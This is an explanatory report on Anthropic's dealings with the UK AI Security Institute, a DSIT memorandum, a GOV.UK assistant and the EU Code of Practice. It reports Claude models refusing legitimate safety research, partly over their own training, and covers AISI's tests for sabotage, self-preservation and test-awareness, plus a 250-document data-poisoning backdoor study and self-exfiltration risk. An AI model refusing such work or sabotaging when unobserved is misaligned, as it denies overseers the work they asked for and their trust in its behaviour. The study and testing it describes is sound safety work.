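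Just 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, while 100 never worked reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times as long as the smallest model's. With 250 documents, the backdoor took longest to appear in the smallest model and was weakest there, although the model's output still degraded well past the point of clear breakdown. With 500 documents, the results for different model sizes were hard to tell apart.

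The result is strong because the sample is large for this kind of work and the method is public, so another laboratory could repeat it. But the largest model tested was small by commercial standards, and a backdoor that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Earlier studies had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write flawed code or ignore its safety training. The researchers did not know whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough for those backdoors, or for much larger models. A company's later training might also remove the backdoor.

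UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, which announced the study, reported that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed". Anthropic argued that publishing the study would help defenders more than attackers, though it could give attackers ideas, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training data, and someone who can plant one page can make it longer.

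The study was joint research rather than an inspection of Claude. It didn't require AISI to have access to an unreleased product, and the result was relevant to every company that trains models on text from the internet.

### Tests for misalignment

By the autumn of 2025, AISI was testing whether Claude might act against its developers' intentions, as well as what criminals might do with it. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, record some of this work, though they can be brief about outside testers. The section on third-party assessments in the August card for Claude Opus 4.1 is less than a page long.

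The testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, is better documented. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of companies' disclosures, gives 22 September as the date AISI got access to an early snapshot. AISI looked for behaviour such as attempts at self-preservation and checked whether the model could tell it was being tested. AISI also varied features of the test setting to find out which ones affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic then tried to reproduce outside testers' initial findings on both the snapshots and the final version.

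A week is short for this kind of work. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that at least one outside tester had continuous access for two to three weeks. Anthropic's outside testers could publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, and the system card carried Anthropic's own summary of them. But as the British government had asked in 2023, Anthropic did not store the testers' questions and answers.

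AISI published its own results in November, in *Investigating models for misalignment*. It tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in a simulated AI company. Each model played a research assistant and received safety-related tasks, some of which would change the behaviour or independence of future models. AISI wanted to know whether the models would sabotage the work, for example by adding subtle errors. The testers could read the Claude models' full written reasoning, but not GPT-5's.

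They found no sabotage by any of the three. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research, giving reasons such as concern about the direction of the research or about taking part in their own training. Open refusal is much less worrying than secret sabotage, but it would be a practical problem for a company that relied on Claude for safety research.

To find out whether the models might have recognised the test, AISI took tasks from its staff's real use of Claude and ran them through the simulation. The models could not reliably tell the simulated versions from the originals, so the simulated setting was fairly convincing. But when AISI asked them to compare the sabotage tests with ordinary work, they could still pick out the tests. AISI also pointed out that its method might not catch a capable model that attempted sabotage only when confident of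 success. The absence of sabotage is encouraging, but these limitations make it weaker evidence. AISI has since improved the tests and used them on models that Anthropic released in 2026, including Mythos Preview.

### Whether any release changed

Anthropic is not known to have delayed a Claude release in 2024 or 2025 because of something AISI found. An outsider might not notice a short delay, since AI companies seldom announce launch dates far in advance. But Anthropic's September 2025 account does not mention one, even though the company had good reason to publicize the testers' influence.

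AISI and CAISI tested versions of the classifiers on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before those models launched, and Anthropic said it used weaknesses found both before and after deployment to strengthen them. Some users therefore probably had better safeguards at launch than they would have had without this testing, although Anthropic did not specify which fixes it made before launch. Anthropic also had the institutes' findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither institute described any change Anthropic made as a result.

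Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, was more suspicious. He described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies, and saw this as part of a wider attempt to avoid strict British and American rules. The deeper access of 2025 is consistent with that reading. It gave AISI more to work with and made the voluntary system look better, but left Anthropic free to decide what to share next time.

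## February 2025 to 2026: the memorandum with the UK science department and the work that followed

While AISI was testing Claude's safeguards in 2025, its parent department was planning to use Claude. On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, and Dario Amodei signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in public services and the wider economy. The government announced it the next day, in the same press release as AISI's change of name.

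### The text and its legal status

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about 400 words long. In the opening part, the two sides call AI a "defining opportunity" and say they want to develop it responsibly, without committing to any action.

The second part of the memorandum describes work DSIT and Anthropic had already begun. They were exploring how AI tools could help people find government information and services online, and wanted to establish good practice for using frontier models in the public sector. The government would put public needs, privacy and trust first. DSIT and Anthropic would also continue their research with AISI into the abilities and security risks of AI systems, and work together to reduce those risks.

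The memorandum's clause on AISI refers to a "research collaboration" but does not mention testing before release, versions without safeguards or any particular model. Anthropic could therefore have withheld its next model from AISI without breaching the memorandum. The much deeper access that Anthropic described that September must have depended on other agreements or on its goodwill.

In the third part, the two sides "intend" to explore four more areas. One is scientific research, where Anthropic would contribute its models and Britain its researchers and data. Another is the supply chain for advanced AI and Britain's future infrastructure, with no detail on whether this means chips, electricity or data centres. A third is support for start-ups and universities through Anthropic's "systems and tools", which is also a way for Anthropic to find customers.

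The fourth area is the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company had launched that week. Anthropic uses anonymised conversations on its Claude.ai website to study how AI affects jobs and the economy, and offered the results to help Britain plan its workforce and innovation policies. Anthropic can observe how people use AI, while an official survey has to rely on what they report. But its data cover only Claude users, who may not resemble British workers in general, and the company decides what to measure and publish. The Index does not appear in Anthropic's January 2026 account of what followed from the memorandum.

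The closing terms make the memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Neither side could sue the other for failing to act on it, and any separate contract between them, such as one on confidentiality, would remain in force. The awkwardly worded final sentence, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", presumably means that signing would neither help nor hurt Anthropic when it bid for government work. Rival suppliers had reason to want that assurance, since Anthropic's chief executive had just signed a document with the minister whose department would be buying.

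Nothing in the memorandum is enforceable. It also has no budget, deadlines or targets, so it is hard to judge, even informally, whether either side has kept to it.

Anthropic was the first partner, but the government said at the time that it wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies, and it signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025.

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, signed on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), also has no legal effect, but Anthropic agreed to more in it than in the British one. The company agreed to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres and to explore expanding its presence in the country. The Economic Index clause lists the industries to study: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The Australian text also rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and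 regulatory decisions, while the British text covers only procurement.

The two documents also list their areas of cooperation in a different order. The Australian one starts with exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute and ends with help for the public service. The British memorandum puts public services first, followed by AISI, with the aim of reducing risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". Britain already had a working relationship with Anthropic on testing and perhaps felt less need to write it down. It mainly wanted this document to bring help with public services and growth.

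### The renaming of AISI

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose work would include finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Further down, the press release described the agreement with Anthropic as the work of a new Sovereign AI unit.

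In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) interpreted the change as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris. US Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Meyer saw a similar emphasis in Kyle's remarks about unleashing growth. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to consider bias and discrimination a priority. He worried that nobody would now deal with a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through AISI.

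The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In his letter to the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle added that other parts of his department were handling bias through a prize scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy).

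The critics have the better case on bias. Moving that work elsewhere may have been sensible, but it was a change from the 2023 launch, which had put bias within the institute's remit. Meyer pointed out that AISI had even invited grant applications on the subject.

AISI seems to have kept studying the possibility of AI escaping human control, although Meyer thought it had stopped. In his letter, Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the government must not ignore this. AISI's tests of Claude for sabotage that year are evidence that the government did not ignore it.

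For Anthropic the narrower remit was convenient, since it centred on the risks that the company had already wanted governments to test.

### The GOV.UK assistant

The most concrete product of the memorandum so far is a plan for a Claude-based assistant on GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The assistant would guide people through tasks such as renewing passports, looking up benefits and paying taxes.

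DSIT publicly began its search for a supplier on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after the signing. Its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) described a three-phase process of "scan", "pilot" and "scale". During the scan, DSIT had held "two-way partnerships with AI vendors" to learn what their systems could do. The notice does not name those vendors, but Anthropic's memorandum fits the description. A pilot would follow in 2025/26 for people aged 16 to 34 who wanted help with education, apprenticeships and careers. If it worked, DSIT hoped to offer a national service to everyone in 2026/27.

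DSIT aimed the notice at companies with their own large language models. It told consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI that the early stage would not be relevant to them unless they joined another bidder. It gave interested companies six days' notice of a half-hour webinar. The competition was formally open, but only a few companies in the world could have led a strong bid.

The tender followed on 18 August. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025) invited bids by 12 September and valued the contract at £0. The contract was estimated to run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT would judge bids on technical quality, since there was no price to compare. By then the first use had changed from young people's careers to helping people enter or return to work.

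The trade association techUK explained the contract's zero value in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025). The winner would work unpaid for 12 months, with a "clear pathway to production deployment", and DSIT would probably buy supporting services such as security and testing through smaller paid contracts. DSIT had marked the tender as suitable for small businesses, but techUK acknowledged that unpaid work would limit who could take part. It also saw a chance for a large AI company to set the template for AI in public services around the world.

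In January 2026 Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it. The latest copy of the procurement record, from March 2026, has the two notices from 2025 but no award notice, so the number of bidders and their scores are unknown. DSIT may have thought it didn't have to publish an award notice for a contract with no price.

The planned assistant is agentic, meaning it should take steps on a user's behalf as well as answer questions. It would give jobseekers career advice, help them find training, explain the support available and refer them to the right service for their circumstances. It would remember earlier conversations so that people did not have to start again each time, and users could control what it remembered or opt out. This memory would make the assistant more useful than a search box, but it also makes privacy harder to protect, because a conversation about unemployment can easily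 turn to health, debt or family trouble.

Anthropic's engineers were to work with staff at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, so that the government could eventually maintain the system independently. This partly addresses the worry that free work leads to dependence on the supplier. Civil servants who can maintain the software around Claude would still need Claude, or would have to adapt the system to another model. Whatever the memorandum said about procurement, a company that had spent a year working on GOV.UK's systems would also know more about them than its rivals when the paid contract came up.

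GDS has already changed suppliers once, though. Its experimental chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is a separate tool that finds relevant passages in government guidance and uses a language model to write an answer from them. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reported that the chatbot originally used OpenAI's technology and had moved to Claude by January 2026. GDS gets Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Replacing the model in an assistant that remembers people and acts for them would probably be harder, but the precedent should give the government some bargaining power.

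A free contract can still cost the taxpayer money. On 26 January 2026 the government awarded a £99,000 contract for two months of cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative" (Contracts Finder, 2026). The listing does not link the work to Anthropic's pilot, but techUK had told companies to expect paid contracts of this kind.

The pilot has been slow. Anthropic was selected almost four months after the contract's estimated start, and at that point DSIT expected trials to begin later in 2026. Neither the government nor Anthropic is known to have announced a launch or any results by early December, two months after the original end date. National rollout in 2026/27 now looks unlikely.

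GOV.UK Chat is further along. In May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *Developing GOV.UK Chat* reported clear evidence that the tool saved people time, and GDS had begun to open it to more users. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) described early work on letting people carry out simple transactions through the chatbot and on passing them to the right department's support staff. These features would bring it close to what the jobseekers' assistant is meant to do, and GDS may end up with one product instead of two.

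When Anthropic announced the assistant, it also described its growing investment in Britain. Its London office employed AI researchers and was hiring for sales, policy and business customer support. Its business customers included the advertising group WPP and the London Stock Exchange Group. The memorandum contains no promise about jobs or offices, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic would probably have expanded in London anyway.

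### One department as customer and tester

From February 2025 to July 2026, DSIT wanted Anthropic to provide a good, free assistant through GDS, while also wanting to find out through AISI what was wrong with Claude. A minister responsible for both could be tempted to avoid a quarrel over a bad test result while the company's engineers were working unpaid on a flagship project, and AISI could see this without being told. AISI already depended on Anthropic's permission for access, and the assistant gave DSIT a second reason to keep the company happy.

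Anthropic also has a stake in the overlap. In January 2026 it wrote that its work with AISI would inform how it deployed Claude in the public sector. This is reasonable, and it also helps Anthropic promote Claude, because a government test lends credibility to a product the same government uses.

However, AISI doesn't license models or approve them for government use, so it had no approval decision to soften in exchange for free engineering. It was also a separate team from GDS. A department about to offer Claude to millions of people had a strong interest in learning of its faults early, since ministers would take the blame if the assistant gave dangerous advice. The government also said, in the February 2025 statement published by UK Parliament, that growth from AI depended on reducing its risks.

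No public evidence shows that AISI went easier on Claude because of the memorandum. In November 2025, while DSIT was choosing or had just chosen a supplier, AISI reported that two Claude models often refused legitimate safety research. But one critical publication doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, and AISI keeps much of its work private, so outsiders would have trouble spotting a report that it had toned down or never written.

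The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 separated the two teams but did not end the conflict. GDS, which is building the assistant, moved to the enlarged culture department. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which also took over responsibility for getting civil servants and public bodies to use more AI.

### Former officials at Anthropic

Anthropic hired senior people from the British government during the same period. The best known is Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, who became a paid, part-time senior adviser in October 2025.

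Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) found no sign that the job was a reward for anything Sunak had done in office. The government had signed its agreements with Anthropic only after he left. The committee was more worried that people could reasonably see the appointment as offering the company unfair access and influence, at a time of heavy lobbying over how to regulate AI.

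It therefore set these conditions:

- He must not use privileged information from his time in office. This has no end date.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the UK government for Anthropic or use his contacts there to benefit the company.
- For the same two years, he must not advise Anthropic on bids for, or contracts with, the UK government.
- He must also limit his advice in that time to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid matters that conflict with his work as prime minister.
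- He must not start any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf during those two years.

Sunak described the role as something like an internal think tank and said he would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had founded. Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the British government and that it had set up internal procedures to follow the conditions.

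Most of these strict terms ran for two years from Sunak's departure in July 2024, a date given in ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, and expired in July 2026. The committee finished its advice 14 months after he left, so they covered only about nine months of his time at Anthropic. The separate ban on paid lobbying by members of Parliament applies for as long as he is one. ACOBA itself closed on 12 October 2025, three days after it last updated the letter, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, a notice about another former official.

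Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, had joined Anthropic before him. ACOBA published its advice on Booth-Smith's post in June 2025. He worked in external affairs, which is much closer to lobbying than Sunak's internal role.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 caused more trouble. He joined as managing director of international affairs, in charge of the company's dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to go on chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. Clifford had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and later wrote the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT used the plan's "scan, pilot, scale" method to choose Anthropic as its GOV.UK supplier, but that doesn't mean Clifford had any part in the choice.

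The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Parliament's science committee that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter dated two days after the public announcement, and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

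Clifford decided to resign from ARIA two days later. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from the agency's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. He remained as chair until 6 November under tighter rules, which barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic.

Clifford's resignation dealt with the conflict at ARIA but not with the objection raised in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, an opinion article for openDemocracy (Darling, 2026). The objection was that Clifford was supposed to champion British start-ups against American dominance of technology, but they would now have to compete with him as a lobbyist for an American company. He also knew better than almost anyone how the government had negotiated for access to Anthropic's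 models, because he had explained those negotiations to MPs on the government's behalf in 2023.

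## What the EU Code of Practice requires and how it was drafted

The AI Act is binding, unlike the British memorandum, but the text that came into force on 1 August 2024 was too general for a company like Anthropic to know exactly what to do. For example, Article 55 requires such a company to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. It doesn't specify which risks to test for, how long the tests should take, who should run them, or how many days count as undue delay.

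The Act left details like these to a code of practice, since they would have dated quickly in a law that takes years to amend. The AI Office had nine months to arrange the code.

### The drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, and they started in September 2024. The chairs of the working groups on safety were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. The experts published drafts on 14 November and 19 December 2024 and on 11 March 2025. They missed their deadline of 2 May and delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

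About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, according to Euronews (2025), but not on equal terms. In each round, the chairs held separate workshops for the companies that build general-purpose models. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says this was because these companies were the Code's main addressees. That is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else from the workshops.

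*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, reports that the other 350 or so organisations attended crowded online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes of the companies' workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers.

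The investigation was written by campaigners and relies partly on anonymous sources, but the European Commission confirms that separate workshops were held in every round. The investigators also traced one change to the companies' requests. The second draft treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to make this assessment optional, and the third draft did so. The drafters explained that other laws dealt better with such risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, replied that existing laws did not cover the risks general-purpose models pose to fundamental rights.

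In a confidential paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of unnamed model providers called deep access to a model's inner workings for outside evaluators a "red line". They wanted outsiders to use only a programming interface, and companies to decide whether to publish the results. They also wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only if a company lacked the expertise to do it and could not show that its model added no risk. The final text instead makes outside evaluation the norm and allows deeper access where appropriate. Lobbying seems to have weakened the Code more on fundamental rights and copyright than on catastrophic risks.

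Companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. Tech Policy Press criticised EU politicians for measuring the Code's success by big companies' signatures, which let those companies threaten not to sign. The last round of drafting caused more suspicion. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes a letter in which members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant late changes. They said these changes had removed elements of public transparency. An industry association still found the result too prescriptive.

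Anthropic's part in this is mostly unknown. Corporate Europe Observatory names it among the companies reportedly invited to the workshops, but an invitation doesn't show what Anthropic asked for. The company is not known to have published a position on any of the drafts. The position paper doesn't establish Anthropic's view either, because it does not name its endorsers and says it may not fully express each company's views. Endorsing the paper's resistance to outside assessment would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's March 2024 essay, which argued that a company's own tests were insufficient.

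One meeting is on record from before the drafting began, between Anthropic's Jack Clark and the head of the Commission's digital directorate on 28 February 2024. Vranken requested the notes on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory in *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic*. The Commission released a document with parts blacked out to protect commercial interests. The visible parts dealt with the misuse of Claude in elections and with safe AI development. Vranken appealed, and more than five months later the Commission had still not given him a decision.

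### The three chapters

The Transparency chapter gives companies a standard form for documenting a model. Most of what they enter stays with them until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it and states a legal basis for the request.

Under the Copyright chapter, a company adopts a copyright policy and makes named people responsible for it. The company also promises not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when collecting text from the web, and to keep its crawlers away from sites known for piracy.

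These two chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on Safety and Security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk, a small group that includes Anthropic. It contains ten commitments. The third draft had 16, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text isn't necessarily weaker, since the drafters may have merged some commitments rather than dropped them.

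### A new Claude model under the safety chapter

The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, follows a model from development to retirement.

Anthropic first needs a written framework that explains how it assesses risks, what would count as too much risk, who in the company is responsible, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of danger. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the EU market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, Anthropic must review the framework and check whether the company has followed it.

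Next, Anthropic identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Anthropic must also look for other risks. Discrimination reappears in a long list of examples, which ranges from privacy to the environment. But the company decides whether any of these risks is a systemic risk in its model.

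For each risk, the developer works out how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough for the estimate. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as criminals seeking to misuse the model would, and should have a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. AISI had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

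Anthropic then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced them, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Whether the risks are acceptable is the most important decision in the process, and Anthropic makes it under criteria it wrote itself. The AI Office can object later, but no official has to approve the model first.

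Anthropic must also protect the model against theft. At a minimum, it must guard against an outside team of about ten experienced professionals who already have serious hacking infrastructure and spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems. The listed measures include encryption, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, and background checks on staff who could access those parameters. Anthropic may use different measures if they achieve the same objectives.

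All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office. It must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the test results, at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test, and a general description of how Anthropic plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the company may submit it as late as launch day. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report with the main argument without delay. Officials therefore get a record of why Anthropic released a model, but may have no time to examine it before the release. For its most capable models, Anthropic must normally update the report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication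 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Qualified outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. One exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model's scores on relevant tests must be no higher, apart from minor differences, and it must not raise any materially different risk. A small, cheap Claude might qualify, but a new flagship probably wouldn't, because customers buy flagships for being more capable.

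The other exception applies if the company searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that uses this exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. The exception is sensible in a field with few experts, but a company could abuse it by making only a token effort to search.

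After releasing a model, Anthropic must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The deadline for sending the AI Office a first report on an incident depends on the harm. It runs from when Anthropic learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

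| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Further reports follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

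The chapter is less clear about a model that Anthropic builds but does not offer in Europe. The duty to assess risk covers development before release. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman saying in April 2026 that the duty extended to services that "may or may not be offered in Europe", and the chapter's wording supports him. But the deadline for the Model Report depends on when the model goes on the EU market, so Anthropic could have to assess a model it keeps out of Europe without any deadline for sharing the assessment.

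### What Anthropic already did

Anthropic first published its own rules for dangerous models in 2023. The version in force when the Code appeared was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. It sets capability thresholds. For example, a model that might be able to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon must meet the AI Safety Level 3 standard.

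| Step | The Code | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with defined danger levels | Weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks, manipulation | Weapons, automated AI research |
| Full assessment | Before each release, reusing work that still applies | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements |
| Outside testing | Compulsory, with two exceptions | Advice from outside experts; outside test results used "when available" |
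| Information for governments | Full report to the AI Office | Notice to a US government body if a model needs more than basic safeguards |
| Serious incidents | First report to the AI Office in 2 to 15 days | Internal procedures, with no deadline for telling a government |

Much of the Code would have been familiar to Anthropic's staff. They already tested versions of models without safety training, wrote a report arguing that a model was safe enough, and sent it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision. Anthropic's own policy went further than the Code in one respect. Under it, the company committed to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures, whereas the Code allows a company to do that review itself.

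The Code's biggest addition to Anthropic's own policy was the range of risks it covered. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, only a promise to keep studying it and to test models before or after release. It left out persuasion because the company thought it was not yet well enough understood. It addressed loss of control indirectly, by requiring the company to explain, once a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. The Code requires a full assessment of all three risks before release. Cyber-attacks were the risk that mattered most in Anthropic's dealings with Europe in 2026.

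Whether Anthropic's security standards meet the Code's minimum depends on the model. The Level 3 standard, which Claude Opus 4 had to meet, requires protection against criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, and it looks at least as demanding as the Code on outside attackers. Models below Level 3 only needed protection from "most opportunistic attackers". The Code would require protection against ten professionals with €1 million, unless a more capable model is already available for anyone to download.

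Anthropic's May 2025 update excluded employees with access to the systems that run the model from the threats its Level 3 standard must guard against, because it judged that the risks at that level didn't justify the effort. Two months later, the Code listed insiders, including senior researchers, among the threats a company must plan for. In its July statement on the Code, Anthropic cited the update as an example of why rules should stay flexible. Anthropic could perhaps satisfy the Code with background checks and tight limits on access, without claiming that these would stop a determined senior engineer.

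The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without comparable ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to admit this and press the US government to act. The Code has no such exception, so a signatory that wanted the same freedom would have to change its criteria for acceptable risk and justify the change to the AI Office.

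In the July statement, Anthropic wrote that the Code's frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had intended the policy as a model for regulators, and the frameworks clearly resemble it. But other companies had similar policies by then, and the drafters do not credit Anthropic's in particular.

Anthropic has since changed the policy a great deal, replacing it with version 3.0 in February 2026. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists sections on risk reports and external review, both closer to the Code than the 2025 text was. Anthropic can rewrite this policy whenever its board agrees. It can also rewrite its framework under the Code, but must send the AI Office the new version and explain what changed and why.

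### The legal effect of signing

A company signs by sending the Commission a form from someone with the authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. Signing does not make the Code legally binding on the company, but *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, calls the Code the "default" way to show compliance.

The main benefit of signing is a recognised way to prove compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A signatory therefore knows roughly what officials will check, and should have less paperwork. Article 101 of the Act adds a smaller benefit by requiring the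 Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the same duties by "alternative adequate means", so it has to design its own methods and persuade officials that they are good enough. A company can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

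The chapter by Samwald and colleagues states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law even if it had carried out every measure. The Act gives the stronger protection of a legal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow official European technical standards, and only to the extent that those standards cover the duty in question.

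The Commission can fine a signatory for breaching the Act but not merely for departing from the Code, though a departure would give officials an obvious reason to ask questions.

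## July 2025 to July 2026: Anthropic signs, Meta refuses, and the first year under the Code

Companies had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the Code, between its publication on 10 July 2025 and the start of the AI Act's duties on 2 August. The French company Mistral committed first. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code as it stood.

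Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July. Microsoft indicated at about the same time that it would probably sign. Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, a date given by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google then agreed too, but its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It objected in particular to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

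The Commission published the list on 1 August with 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon and IBM. Two versions of the European Commission's page show that the list later grew to 28 full signatories and then shrank to 21. The organisations no longer listed, such as Accexible and Lawise, are little known and presumably don't build general-purpose models. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but no large developer has done so. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not joined.

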